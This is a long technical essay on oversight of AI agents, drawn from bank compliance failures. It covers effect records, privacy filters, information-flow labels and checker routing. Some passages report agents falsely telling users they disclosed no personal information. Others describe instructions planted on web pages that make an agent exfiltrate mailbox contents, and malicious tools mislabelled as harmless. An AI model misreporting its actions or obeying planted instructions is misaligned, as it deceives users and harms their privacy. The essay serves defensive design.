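Human resources was involved in almost every case, because the cases concerned hiring, training, bonuses and dismissals. Its systems held a lot of information, but the department had no way to consolidate it. In February 2013, the head of corporate security sent the human resources director a table showing 935 terminations and resignations over sales violations in 2011 and 1,142 in 2012. The director did not recall reading it in detail.

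The employment lawyers focused on the cost of lawsuits by dismissed employees, which was small. A count in 2013 showed that all the sales cases of the previous year and a half had settled for less than a million dollars. Some of the lawyers recognized from about 2011 that sales pressure was a root cause and that the bank's reputation was at risk. But the department as a whole still saw the cases as employees cheating a bonus scheme, with no effect on customers, and so underestimated the need to raise the alarm.

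Audit rated the bank's processes for detecting violations "Effective" in December 2013, because the bank was finding violations, investigating them and firing the people responsible. It had also reviewed the bonus plans in 2012 to see whether they encouraged misconduct, but it mainly read the plan documents and interviewed no bankers. One witness from Audit said the first and second lines were responsible for how the plans worked in practice. But those colleagues were in no position to press the question, because the risk managers inside the Community Bank answered mainly to the head of that business, and the bank's chief risk officer had little power beyond persuasion.

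Each department had a sensible answer to its own question, since the lawsuits were cheap and the bank did catch and fire offenders. But no department had the job of explaining why about a thousand people a year were breaking the same rules.

A manager in Internal Investigations had already explained this in August 2004, writing that employees believed they could not reach their targets without cheating and were afraid of losing their jobs. The manager recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the targets. The chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and human resources staff, among others, received this, but the directors found no evidence that any of them took it further. A memo that December to the future head of the Community Bank left out what the manager had written. Since the right people had the finding, a duty to pass on facts would not have been enough unless somebody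 also had a duty to act on them.

Staff in the control departments also defined "customer harm" too narrowly. They counted fees and penalties but not misuse of a customer's personal information, so well into 2015 they believed the practices caused no harm. Under the same definition, the rent payment would be harmless because the tenant loses only money she owed.

### The objection that the directors were too kind to the board

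American Banker's *Where the Wells Fargo scandal report falls short* (2017) points out that a committee of the board was judging the board's own conduct. Three of the committee's four members had been directors since at least 2009. The committee's report mostly portrays the board as trying to solve the problem while executives withheld information from it. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank and receives much of the blame in the report, declined to be interviewed on legal advice, and her lawyer rejected the findings as one-sided.

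The directors criticized the board for centralizing risk management too late, accepting vague assurances from managers, and not pushing harder for Tolstedt's removal. But they stressed that nobody had identified sales practices to the board as a "noteworthy risk" before 2014.

However, the bank's federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), reported in its *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) that the board had received regular reports since 2005 in which sales violations were the largest category of internal ethics complaints and dismissals. Both statements can be true, since a number in a routine report is different from a warning. Still, the OCC's finding suggests that the board was less a victim of the other departments' silence than another group that had the figures and did not ask what caused them.

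The objection barely weakens the finding about the departments, because the OCC found the same fault in itself. Its operational risk, enterprise risk and compliance risk teams had each reviewed the sales practices, and the review recommended that they work together better on such issues. The OCC also kept its own whistleblower cases in three separate systems. In January 2010, OCC examiners asked Tolstedt about 700 whistleblower complaints. She replied that the bank's culture encouraged people to complain, and the review found no evidence that the examiners investigated the cause further.

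Karp, Gonzalez and Desai (2017), in *Lessons Learned from the Wells Fargo Sales Practices Investigation Report*, read the directors' findings as strong support for centralized and independent control departments. Their reading is fair, but one bank's history without a comparison cannot show that centralization would have been enough, and a case at another company suggests it might not have been.

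### One boss, and still a gap

MoneyGram transfers money through thousands of local outlets. Its fraud department counted how many customers had reported fraud at each outlet. Those counts would have been valuable to the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports, but according to the Justice Department's *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*, Thomas Haider, the chief compliance officer, set up the program so that the analysts generally did not receive them. FinCEN reports that he admitted this as part of the settlement.

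Crowell & Moring's *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* notes that both departments worked for Haider. He also had the authority to cut off outlets. Spreadsheets from April 2007 identified 49 outlets, but he left the vast majority in business after the sales department objected. So the company had one accountable officer with the necessary power, but he did not use it, and the facts did not reach the analysts.

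In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, building on work by the French psychologist Jacques Leplat, writes that accidents tend to cluster at the boundaries between controllers and where their control overlaps. At one steelworks, a signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to repair it.

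People inside an organization can find it hard to tell a gap in oversight from an overlap. Wells Fargo's audit and risk departments could both have examined how the bonus plans worked, but in practice neither oversaw them. The same thing can happen if the payments checker and the privacy checker both receive the subject line, because each team may assume that the other has a rule for it. A diagram of the system would make this look safer than using one checker, since it would show the text going to two.

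### How banks rejoin the parts

In several enforcement cases, institutions had relevant facts that never reached their compliance staff. FinCEN's *Advisory to U.S. Financial Institutions on Promoting a Culture of Compliance* (2014) later named three possible reasons. The institution may have had no way to share the facts, staff may not have recognized their relevance, or someone may have deliberately kept them from compliance. These problems need different remedies. A new data feed fixes the first but not the third, which was the problem at MoneyGram.

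The advisory also gives concrete duties. A fraud team should share what it learns. When the legal department gets a subpoena from a government agency, it should tell compliance, so that compliance can review the customer's account. One named individual with enough knowledge and authority has to coordinate the whole program, and somebody independent should test it. The sales unit should have no veto over dropping an agent that brings in business.

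Two years later, FinCEN's *Advisory to Financial Institutions on Cyber-Events and Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2016) extended this to cybersecurity. In one of its examples, attackers flood a money-transfer company with internet traffic, and an unauthorized $2,000 transfer goes out while the security staff are dealing with the flood. The security team sees an outage and the payments team sees a small fraud, but the company should file a single report on both because the first event was used to hide the second.

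Teams can also share facts before any money is lost. Malicious software sometimes contains the payment instructions it is meant to carry out. A cybersecurity team that finds such instructions can give them to the anti-money-laundering team, which can look for matching transfers. In return, the anti-money-laundering team can tell the cybersecurity team what to guard against.

Some banks go further and combine their fraud and anti-money-laundering teams. A lighter option is a shared case file, where both teams read and add to one record of a customer or incident but still make their own decisions. A shared file would have helped at Wells Fargo, where several departments each held some of the cases, provided someone had the job of reading the whole file.

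The evidence that joint teams catch more crime is thin. CeFPro Connect reports a 2025 survey of 30 people in which 80% of mid-sized US institutions described active coordination between the two functions, and over two-thirds had saved at least $1 million a year by consolidating systems. One of the two firms behind the survey, Hawk, sells software for this purpose. The survey measured savings and opinions but did not compare the crimes that joint and separate teams detected. Protiviti's *Compliance Insights* reports that financial institutions also tried to merge the functions in the early 2000s, often without success. The well-documented failures of separate teams are therefore a clearer argument for sharing facts than for merging departments.

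### What the law lets banks share

A bank may not disclose to a customer a suspicious activity report about them, or any information that would reveal that one exists. Disclosure could warn a suspect, discourage banks from reporting, or endanger the people who file reports. Many bank staff took this rule to mean they could hardly speak to a customer about a suspicious payment at all.

A bank may not tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report. The Federal Reserve, FDIC, FinCEN, NCUA and OCC's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) explains that this secrecy does not cover the underlying facts, transactions and documents. The bank may tell the customer that it has delayed a payment because of suspected fraud, or ask what the payment is for. It may also discuss dates, amounts and parties,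 even if a well-informed customer could guess from them that the bank has filed a report.

Secrecy is a poor reason for bank staff to keep facts from colleagues. FinCEN's *Interagency Guidance on Sharing Suspicious Activity Reports* confirmed in 2006 that a bank may share the information underlying a report within its organization. FinCEN's *Sharing Suspicious Activity Reports by Depository Institutions* later allowed a bank to share the report itself with an affiliate, if the affiliate is also subject to a reporting rule.

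Sharing between institutions falls under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which protects registered institutions from liability when they exchange information voluntarily. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* (2026) describes June 2026 guidance that lets institutions share information based on a suspicion of fraud, and share alerts in real time. For example, one bank could tell another that a customer has added a new payee and immediately sent a large transfer. Institutions still may not share the suspicious activity reports themselves. In American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, the former regulator Daniel Stipano warns that no court has tested the liability protection and that the statute covers money laundering, not fraud.

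Regulators have proposed changes to the wider rules on compliance programs. FinCEN published its proposal, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), in April. Three other agencies proposed a matching rule for banks, and the Federal Reserve proposed its own in July. In late October, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the Federal Reserve's rule as a proposal, and noted that under it supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated technical ones. According to BDO (2026), institutions would have about 12 months to comply once FinCEN's rule is final. SymphonyAI (2026), which sells compliance software, lists a US-based officer among the proposed requirements. Banks must already designate an officer, so a bank that builds agent checks now can safely plan on having one.

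An AI agent makes the secrecy rule harder to follow because it talks to the customer. If it can read a case file that includes the line "report filed", it may repeat that line when the customer asks about a delay, much as the agents in Baek and colleagues' tests passed on unneeded details. A bank can prevent this by storing the status of any report separately from the facts of the case, and by giving the agent access only to the facts it needs. The explanation that comes with a denial can say "held because of suspected fraud", but it should not say "held by the team that is preparing a report".

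### How far the comparison with software goes

Named owners and the duty to pass on facts both carry over to software without much change, but designers have to build in the duty. The investigator who wrote the 2004 memo at Wells Fargo went beyond counting violations and asked what caused them. A checker that can only return one of the four verdicts cannot do that. If the payments checker is a language model that receives the whole subject line, its designers can add a field for anything notable outside its domain and send the contents to the relevant owner.

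Office politics also affects AI checkers, though less visibly. A sales director can't intimidate a checker, but may intimidate the people who set its threshold. MoneyGram's sales department, for example, could have pressed them to make the checker less sensitive.

A bank's anti-money-laundering staff can take weeks to examine transactions because the records remain available, but an agent's checker may have only a second or two. Once the landlord has read the diagnosis, no later review can take it back. It therefore makes sense to divide the work partly by what the company can undo. Disclosures need a check before the action, whereas a search for patterns across many payments can run overnight, and the company can use the results to change the next day's rules.

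No bank could pay privacy staff to read every payment note, but software can do it cheaply, so a company can close a gap that banks have had to accept. The people who handle difficult cases are still scarce, however. FinCEN's 2014 advisory warns that an understaffed compliance department may dismiss alerts improperly or build up a backlog. Five checkers that each raise an occasional false alarm can quickly overload a small team.

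The comparison is weakest on independence. Separation of duties relies on two clerks being unlikely to make the same mistake. Two checkers built on the same language model may make the same mistake regularly. Suppose each misses a fraction *p* of the harmful actions that both of them should catch, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. The fraction that gets past both is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

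If two checkers each miss 10% of the actions they should catch, and their misses are independent, 1% of those actions get past both. That rises to 5.5% if the correlation *ρ* between their misses is 0.5, and to 10% if they always miss the same actions, in which case the second checker adds nothing. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much the benefit of a second checker depends on *ρ*.

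Specialists have less of this problem where their rules differ, because they look for different things, but they still have it where they rely on the same knowledge. If a model does not recognize Northgate as a cancer clinic, the privacy checker built on it will pass the November note, and an automated auditor built on the same model will probably pass it too. A different model or a person is therefore a better third line.

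### Who owns what in the rent payment

Suppose the bank itself offers the tenant her agent, so all the duties fall within one company. The table below assigns each effect to one owner and lists who must supply the facts. It includes the harm a refusal would do, because no specialist department would otherwise have a reason to care about late rent. The last row makes one officer responsible for effects that nobody thought of, and that officer needs the authority to overrule the team that sells the agent.

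| Effect | Owner | Facts the owner needs | Who must supply them | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money goes to the landlord | Payments | Payee, amount, date, and who last changed the payee list | Agent software | Deny the payment |
| Money might reach a sanctioned party | Sanctions | Legal name and country of the recipient | Payments | Deny the payment |
| The subject line reveals the tenant's illness | Privacy | Full text, recipient, relevant parts of the conversation | Payments and agent software | Deny the payment or require a new text |
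| Several harmless notes reveal it together | Privacy | Earlier notes to the same person, across all of that person's accounts | Payments | Deny the payment or require a new text |
| The payment date depends on her treatment | Privacy | Replays of the run with a different calendar entry | Audit | Keep the calendar from the component that picks the date |
| Payments form a suspicious pattern | Anti-money-laundering | Months of transactions, alerts from other teams | Payments, fraud and cybersecurity | File a report and keep its existence from the agent |
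| Somebody other than the tenant caused the payment | Fraud | Her request, login and device data, signs of planted instructions | Cybersecurity and agent software | Hold the payment and contact her |
| An intruder controls the agent or the account | Cybersecurity | Network logs, unusual tool calls | Agent software and fraud | End the session |
| A refusal makes the rent late | Customer service | Due date, every denial and the reason for it | All checkers | Contact the tenant before the due date |
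| Any harm not listed above | The accountable officer | Incidents, complaints and effects without an owner | All owners | Name an owner, or suspend that kind of payment |

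## Listing everything an action does before it is checked

An effect record lists everything an action does, which gives the owners in the table above the facts they need before the agent's call runs. The system writes the record as soon as the agent has planned the call, and the checkers work from it instead of each interpreting the raw call. But if the record leaves out an effect, every checker that relies on it will miss that effect.

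### Why a tool's name is a poor guide

The name `send_money` is accurate, but it doesn't show that the tool can deliver a diagnosis. Other tools have effects that even their descriptions leave out. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 19,200 tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside software. Their program found a mismatch between description and code in 9.93% of the tools, and about a quarter of these mismatches were undeclared side effects. Another 11.3% of the tools had no description.

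One example is a tool that offers a weather lookup. Its code also saves the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and sends the query to an analytics service. A router that chooses checkers by tool name would have no basis for sending a weather query to the privacy checker.

### Value, recipients and the information in each field

The value an action moves is the easiest entry to fill in. For a payment, the entry lists the amount, the two accounts and the date, which ordinary code can copy from the call's arguments. For other tools, the value might be a file, a booking or permission to open a folder.

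The recipients of information include everyone who handles it on the way, as well as the person at the end. In the payment standard x402, for example, an agent asks a web server for something, the server replies with a price, and the agent sends a signed payment. Stantchev (2026) points out in *Hardening x402* that the payment request includes the address of the resource, a description and a reason. This text goes to both the server and a facilitator, the service that settles the payment, before any money moves. A record that listed only the server would miss the facilitator, and cancelling the payment at settlement would be too late to keep the text private.

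The next entry is the information in each field, including fields people don't usually think of as text. A web address such as `/records/john-smith/summary` contains a name and reveals that somebody keeps records on that person. The entry should also include what a recipient could easily work out, such as the fact that the doctor in the note about "Dr Okafor's bill" is an oncologist.

### How well a filter finds personal data

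Stantchev built a program that applies four controls to each x402 payment, in this order:

1. A filter looks for personal data in the three texts and replaces it with placeholders.
2. A spending policy blocks payments that exceed a limit per payment, per day or per server.
3. A replay guard blocks a repeat of a payment already made.
4. An audit log records every decision.

If the filter crashes, the program blocks the payment, because a delay costs less than a leak.

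To test the filter, Stantchev generated 2,000 synthetic payment records containing 875 labelled items of six kinds: names, email addresses, phone numbers, US social security numbers, credit card numbers and bank account numbers. The test covered 42 settings, which differed in the detection method, the kinds of data sought and the confidence threshold. The recommended setting uses a language-processing model as well as fixed text patterns. Its precision was 0.972, so 97.2% of the items it flagged were correct, and its recall was 0.834, so it found 83.4% of the labelled items. The F1 score combines the two:

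F1 = 2 × 0.972 × 0.834 / (0.972 + 0.834) ≈ 0.898

Two lower thresholds reached 0.899, a negligible difference. The results varied much more by type of data. The filter found every email address and card number but only 55.1% of the names. The language model recognizes a name partly from the sentence around it, which a name in a web address lacks. Real payments may contain a different mix of data, so the overall score could be quite different in use.

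This filter would let the rent payment through unchanged, because "December rent, late because of chemotherapy" contains none of the six kinds of data. The company could add health as a seventh kind, but the filter would then also remove the mention of treatment from the tenant's payment to her clinic, which needs it. The filter ignores who receives a text, so it cannot separate proper disclosures from improper ones. It can help fill in the record, but a checker that also sees the recipient has to judge the disclosure.

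### What an agent reveals by its choices

An agent can disclose private information just by opening a page. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) gave browser agents two consecutive tasks on different websites and told them not to reveal the user's personal details to any site. In one example, the agent looks up the user's role in a trade union's member list. It then registers the user for a community event on another site, where people can sign up through one of several organizations, including the union, or on their own. The registration succeeds either way, but if the agent opens the union's page, anyone who reads the event site's log can infer that the user probably belongs to the union.

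The test covered 20 kinds of secret and six models. Agents that had learned the secret picked the matching option in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions and a neutral option in 31.2%. Agents that skipped the first task, and so had no secret to reveal, picked a neutral option 87.2% of the time. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions that leaked the secret, the agent's final response told the user that it had disclosed no personal or account information. When agents had noted beforehand that they must not share the secret, they still leaked it in 56.7% of sessions.

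The agent's own account is therefore a poor source for the effect record. The server's log, or the exact page request the agent is about to send, is more reliable. Recording the available alternatives also helps. Instead of refusing the registration, a checker can then send the agent back to choose a neutral option if one would complete the task.

The websites in this test were simple and synthetic, and the agents kept their full history between tasks, so the leak rate on real sites could be lower. But the tendency also appears on real sites. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) ran shopping agents 1,080 times on Amazon and eBay and found that they revealed irrelevant personal details about five times as often through clicks, scrolling and navigation as through typed text. Part of this gap may arise because shopping involves more clicking than typing. A filter that reads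 only typed text would still miss most of these disclosures.

### What can be undone, and what came before

One action can have both reversible and irreversible effects, so each effect needs its own entry. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) give the example of an agent with a €1,500 budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight.

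In another of their examples, a company withdraws an offer to a supplier that has already acted on it. Withdrawing the offer does not reverse the supplier's action.

Sometimes it is unclear whether an effect has occurred. If the bank's confirmation gets lost and the agent retries the payment, the tenant may pay twice. The record should mark the first attempt's outcome as unknown until the bank confirms it, so the payments checker can hold the second attempt.

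The last entry covers what earlier actions contributed, such as previous notes to the same person, running totals and private material the agent has read. A blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard, explains why this matters even for a harmless-looking tool such as mailbox search, whose risk depends on what else the agent can do in the same session. If the agent can also read web pages written by strangers and send messages, instructions on one of those pages could make it search the mailbox and send out what it finds.

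### The record for the rent payment

For the original payment, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Where the system gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Value moved | $1,200 from the tenant to her landlord on 7 December | Call arguments |
| Recipients | The landlord, both banks, and anyone who reads the landlord's statement | Payee list and a description of how payments travel |
| Information in the fields | The subject line reveals that the tenant is having chemotherapy, and so probably has cancer | A model that reads the text |
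| Information revealed by the act | The rent arrives late; whether the date also depends on her treatment is unknown | Due date; replays with a different calendar |
| What can be undone | The money, if the landlord agrees to return it; the disclosure cannot be undone | Payment rules |
| What earlier actions contributed | The tenant mentioned chemotherapy in this conversation; no earlier note to the landlord mentions her health | Conversation and payment history |

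The entry on the payment date contains an "unknown", which is more useful than a blank because a blank could mean either that the system checked and found nothing or that it never checked.

### Effects declared in advance

The lowest-overhead way to fill in the record is to declare each tool's effects once, when someone writes or installs the tool. MCP allows four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to repeat a call, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. The hints add almost no overhead to a call, but they describe the tool and not the call, so `send_money` has the same four values whether the subject line is "December rent" or a diagnosis. They also can't record the recipients or how to undo an effect.

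Many tools have no hints. Trofimov and Novikov found none on 26.0% of the 98,291 tools they surveyed, but one publisher supplied 45% of all the tools in the survey and filled in every hint. Without that publisher, the share rises to 47.2%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports 58.8% in a random sample of servers, so about half is a better estimate than a quarter.

Even when a hint is present, the software that runs the agent may ignore it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source applications and developer kits and found that marking a tool as destructive changed nothing in 39 of them. Some of those 39 asked for approval with or without the marking, but most never asked. An application also has good reason to distrust hints from an unknown server, because a dishonest server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only.

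A company can avoid much of this by writing its own, more detailed declarations. For `send_money`, it could declare that the subject line reaches the landlord and both banks. The remaining errors are typically omissions, because a declaration written in advance cannot cover what the agent will put in the field.

### Effects inferred by a model

A model that reads the actual call can recognize that chemotherapy implies cancer. This requires an extra model run for each action, which takes time and money. The typical error is a misreading that depends on how the question is worded.

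Shi and colleagues tested how the wording of a prompt affects a model's ability to detect mismatches between a tool's description and its code. When they asked the model whether the two were consistent, it found only 47% of the mismatches. When they asked whether the two were inconsistent, it found all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false. When they asked both ways and used a further prompt to settle disagreements, it found 97% of the mismatches with 4% false alarms.

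The 97% is too high because half of the test sample were tools the program had already flagged. In the full collection, the tools it passed outnumber the flagged ones by about eight to one, so it could have missed more cases. Adjusting for this lowers the figure to roughly 83%, although that estimate is based on only five missed cases. The difference between the two simple questions is still large enough to guide a builder, who should use the effect record's prompt to ask what a payment reveals rather than whether it is harmless.

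Some guardrails have a model predict what will happen several steps later. *SafePred* (2026) reports that such predictions helped a guardrail recognize long-term risks. The later *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that relying more heavily on predictions did not steadily improve safety, could reduce the number of tasks completed, and cost substantially more. An effect record requires less of the model, which only has to describe what the current call does. It is better to leave predictions out of the record, so that a checker does not mistake one for a fact about the payment.

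### Tracking where data came from

The remaining method is information-flow control, which *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes in its survey of privacy in agents. Each piece of data carries a label that stays with it when the agent copies or combines it, and a policy limits where labelled data may go. Of the mechanisms the survey compares, only this one covers both inferences drawn across sessions and leaks that combine several permitted disclosures.

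If the tenant's message about her treatment carries a "health" label, the label passes to any subject line the agent writes from that message. The note about Dr Okafor gets the label too, even though a model without information about the doctor's specialty would not flag it.

Most of the work is in development, because every tool, memory and message channel has to preserve the labels. Label tracking usually errs by being too cautious, as in Schneider and colleagues' system. For example, once the agent has read the tenant's message, a strict tracker would put the health label even on "December rent".

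These errors differ enough that the methods work well together. Ordinary code and the company's own declarations can fill in the value, the recipients and what can be undone. Labels can identify the calls that might contain something private, and a model can then read those calls to see what they reveal. "December rent" would still get a health label, but the label would trigger a closer look instead of a refusal.

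### What richer evidence about a tool gains and loses

A company also has to decide how thoroughly to investigate a tool before writing its declaration. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, tested this with eight benign tools and eight malicious variants of real ones. The malicious variants kept the original descriptions and still did their advertised jobs. The researchers added evidence in stages and had a fixed set of logical rules decide which tools to reject:

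| Evidence available to the rules | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Benign tools rejected (of 8) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 5 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Also the tool's requests to the operating system | 5 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Also its observed effects in a trial run | 6 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Also an analysis of its source code | 7 | 2 | 0.82 |

With descriptions alone, the rules did no better than chance. Observing the tools as they ran allowed the rules to clear every benign tool and catch one more malicious one. Analyzing source code caught another malicious tool but also led the rules to reject two useful ones, because source code shows what a tool could do, including things it may never do in practice. One of the rejected tools was a terminal controller, which has to run commands to be useful.

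The rules admitted no benign tool without restrictions, regardless of the evidence available, so even the setup in the best row would cause some inconvenience. With only 16 tools, one different decision would shift the scores noticeably. The trade-off in the last row plausibly holds for larger collections, but the exact point at which more evidence stops helping probably does not.

The researchers also used the richest evidence to judge 20 scenarios in which an agent called these tools. In one multi-step workflow, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Each tool is acceptable alone, but together they can send private records to an outside service. A hand-coded version of the policy judged all 20 scenarios correctly. Without its rules on combinations, it judged the 12 single-step scenarios correctly but wrongly allowed 4 of the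 8 multi-step ones. The researchers had designed the scenarios and rules together, so the perfect score means little. The drop in accuracy is more informative because the facts about the tools stayed the same, which shows that a detailed effect record does not help if no rule uses the details.

### How much of the record each checker should see

The simplest arrangement is to give every checker the full record, so that none lacks a fact the system has already found. But the company is trying to keep the tenant's diagnosis from a landlord, and this arrangement would also copy it to the payments, fraud and cybersecurity checkers, which have no use for it. Each of them might keep logs or run on another company's model. Lahjouji and Colaco warn that sensitive data leaks through such intermediate channels, which an audit of the agent's final answers would miss.

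Extra information can also hurt performance. Roh and colleagues found that removing irrelevant personal details before a task raised shopping agents' success by up to 17.9%. Those agents weren't checking actions, so the result is only suggestive here. But it fits with Dhodapkar and Pishori's finding that a language-model judge given more context mostly raised more alarms, whether or not the run was safe.

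A narrow slice of the record protects privacy better, but the example of the clinic, the landlord and the lawyer showed that a checker cannot judge a text without knowing who will receive it. The best default is therefore a slice plus selected facts. The owner of each checker can select these facts by listing the entries that the checker's rules mention. The payments rules mention the payee, the amount and the date, so the payments checker does not need the subject line. The privacy rules mention the text, the recipient, the relevant part of the conversation and earlier notes to the same person, so the privacy checker needs almost the whole record. This still leaves only one checker holding the diagnosis, which is easier to secure than five.

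The sanctions checker should probably get the full text of the subject line, because a payment to a sanctioned party is so serious. If the system sent only the names it extracted, the checker would miss every name that the extraction missed. Stantchev's filter missed nearly half, although it did better on ordinary sentences than on web addresses. The bank can limit the privacy risk by running this checker on its own computers and deleting any text that produces no match.

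A checker often needs only an answer, not the data behind it. The fraud checker needs a trusted component to confirm that the tenant asked for this payment, but it doesn't need the conversation in which she mentioned her treatment. After the payment, the company may still need to keep the notes themselves to detect a disclosure that builds up over several months, but only the privacy checker needs access to them.

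The main risk of this arrangement is that a checker won't receive a fact it needs because nobody selected it. The checker should then answer "cannot tell" and name the missing entry. The system can then release just that entry and log the request, unless the law restricts its release, as it does for suspicious activity reports. If a checker keeps requesting the same entry, the checker's owner can add it to the slice.

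## Choosing which checkers review an action

The effect record for the rent payment shows that the landlord would receive both money and a diagnosis, so the payments checker and the privacy checker should both review the call. The router has to choose the checkers for every action before any of them has run. Engineers have studied routing most closely inside language models, where a router sends each piece of text to a few of many small networks called experts. Designers of agent checks have borrowed the vocabulary and some of the methods, but the two problems differ in ways that affect safety.

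### How a language model routes text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers have many experts and each token passes through only a few of them, so the model can store much more without doing more computation per token. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the idea to 1991. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) made it practical at scale, with up to thousands of experts in one layer.

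Their router multiplies a token's vector *x* by a table of learned weights, which gives a score *h*<sub>i</sub> for each expert *i*. It keeps the *k* highest scores and turns them into weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax:

*G*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*h*<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*h*<sub>j</sub>)

The sum runs over the *k* experts it kept. If *E*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, the layer's output is the weighted sum

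*y* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *G*<sub>i</sub> *E*<sub>i</sub>(*x*)

Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and *k* is 2. The router keeps the first two, gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and skips the other two. If the first expert outputs 10 and the second outputs 2, the layer outputs about 7.8.

*Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) found that a router can learn while sending each token to only one expert. Shazeer and colleagues had earlier conjectured that it needed to compare at least two. With 128 experts and little spare capacity, the one-expert model reached a set level of quality in 62.8 hours of training, against 80.1 hours for a two-expert version. With more spare capacity, the two-expert version was slightly faster.

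Left to itself, a router tends to favour the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues explain that these experts then train faster, so the router picks them even more often. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven load during training. The version in *Switch Transformers* is

loss = α *N* Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub> *P*<sub>i</sub>

where *N* is the number of experts, *f*<sub>i</sub> is the share of tokens that go to expert *i*, *P*<sub>i</sub> is the average probability the router gives that expert, and α is 0.01. With four experts and an even load, the part after α equals 1. If every token goes to the first expert, with an average probability of 0.7, it rises to 2.8.

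Each expert also has a capacity, the number of tokens it can process in one batch:

capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

With 800 tokens, four experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert can take 250 tokens. If the router sends 300 to one of them, 50 tokens skip the expert and continue unchanged to the next layer. Fedus and colleagues call these "dropped tokens". In their experiments, dropped tokens typically made up less than 1% of the total.

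Recent open models pick several experts from a larger pool for each token. Li lists Qwen3, which uses 8 of 128, and Kimi K2, which uses 8 of 384. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses 6 of 384, plus one shared expert that processes every token. Its first three expert layers use a fixed formula instead of a learned router to choose experts based on the token's identity.

Balancing methods have changed too, because a strong penalty can harm the model's main task when it conflicts with specialization, as *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes. The method in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) instead adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score. After each training step, the bias falls slightly for overloaded experts and rises for underloaded ones. The bias affects which experts the router picks but not how much their outputs count. DeepSeek-V3 dropped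 no tokens in training or in use, and its successor keeps the bias method alongside a very small penalty.

### What carries over to checkers

A router for checkers needs to score each checker separately, because an action that clearly falls under two domains should get two high scores. Suppose a router gives the payments and privacy checkers scores of 3 each for the rent payment, and three other checkers −2 each. Softmax over all five makes the results sum to 1, so payments and privacy get 0.495 each, and a router that calls every checker above 0.5 would call neither. DeepSeek-V3 instead passes each expert's score through a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−*h*<sub>i</sub>)), which doesn't depend on the other experts' scores and would give both checkers 0.95 here.

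A checker that reviews every action, whichever others the router picks, would also be useful as a counterpart to the shared expert. A bias that affects only selection would let a company call its privacy checker more readily without giving that checker's verdict extra weight.

Other parts of the design depend on what experts are for. In a language model, the experts and the router train together to reduce average error, and nobody assigns an expert its subject. Sending a token to the second-best expert makes the prediction slightly worse. People assign each checker a duty, however, and it may be the only checker with the rules for that duty. Skipping the privacy checker can therefore reveal a diagnosis, while an unnecessary call to it might cost a fraction of a cent.

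For the same reason, a router that picks only one checker cannot handle the rent payment properly, however well it chooses. The number of checkers has to depend on the action, because always picking two would work for the rent payment but leave out a needed checker whenever an action touches three domains.

Balancing the load across the checkers would be harmful. If customers start writing more personal notes on their payments, the privacy checker should get more work. A balancing penalty would push some of those payments to the sanctions checker, which has no rule for them. The company can run more copies of the privacy checker instead. Li describes the same remedy in language models, where operators can copy busy experts without changing which experts the router picks.

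When a checker is overloaded or times out, the action should wait. If the action is dropped from the checker's queue instead, it executes without review, which is more serious than the small loss of quality from a dropped token. For a company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day, a drop rate of 1% would mean 100 unreviewed actions a day.

One failure does carry over from language models. If a company retrains its checkers on the actions they have reviewed, a checker that the router seldom calls gets few new examples and improves less than the others. If the router also learns from which checkers raise valid objections, it may then call that checker even less often.

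### RouteGuard and GuardZoo

Mo and colleagues ran the most detailed test of routing among safety checkers, using a system they built called RouteGuard. They tested it on GuardZoo, their collection of labelled samples from nine existing datasets. Of the unsafe samples, 35.17% violate several harm categories. Three language models independently relabelled each sample. They agreed completely on 62% of the samples, and human annotators settled the rest.

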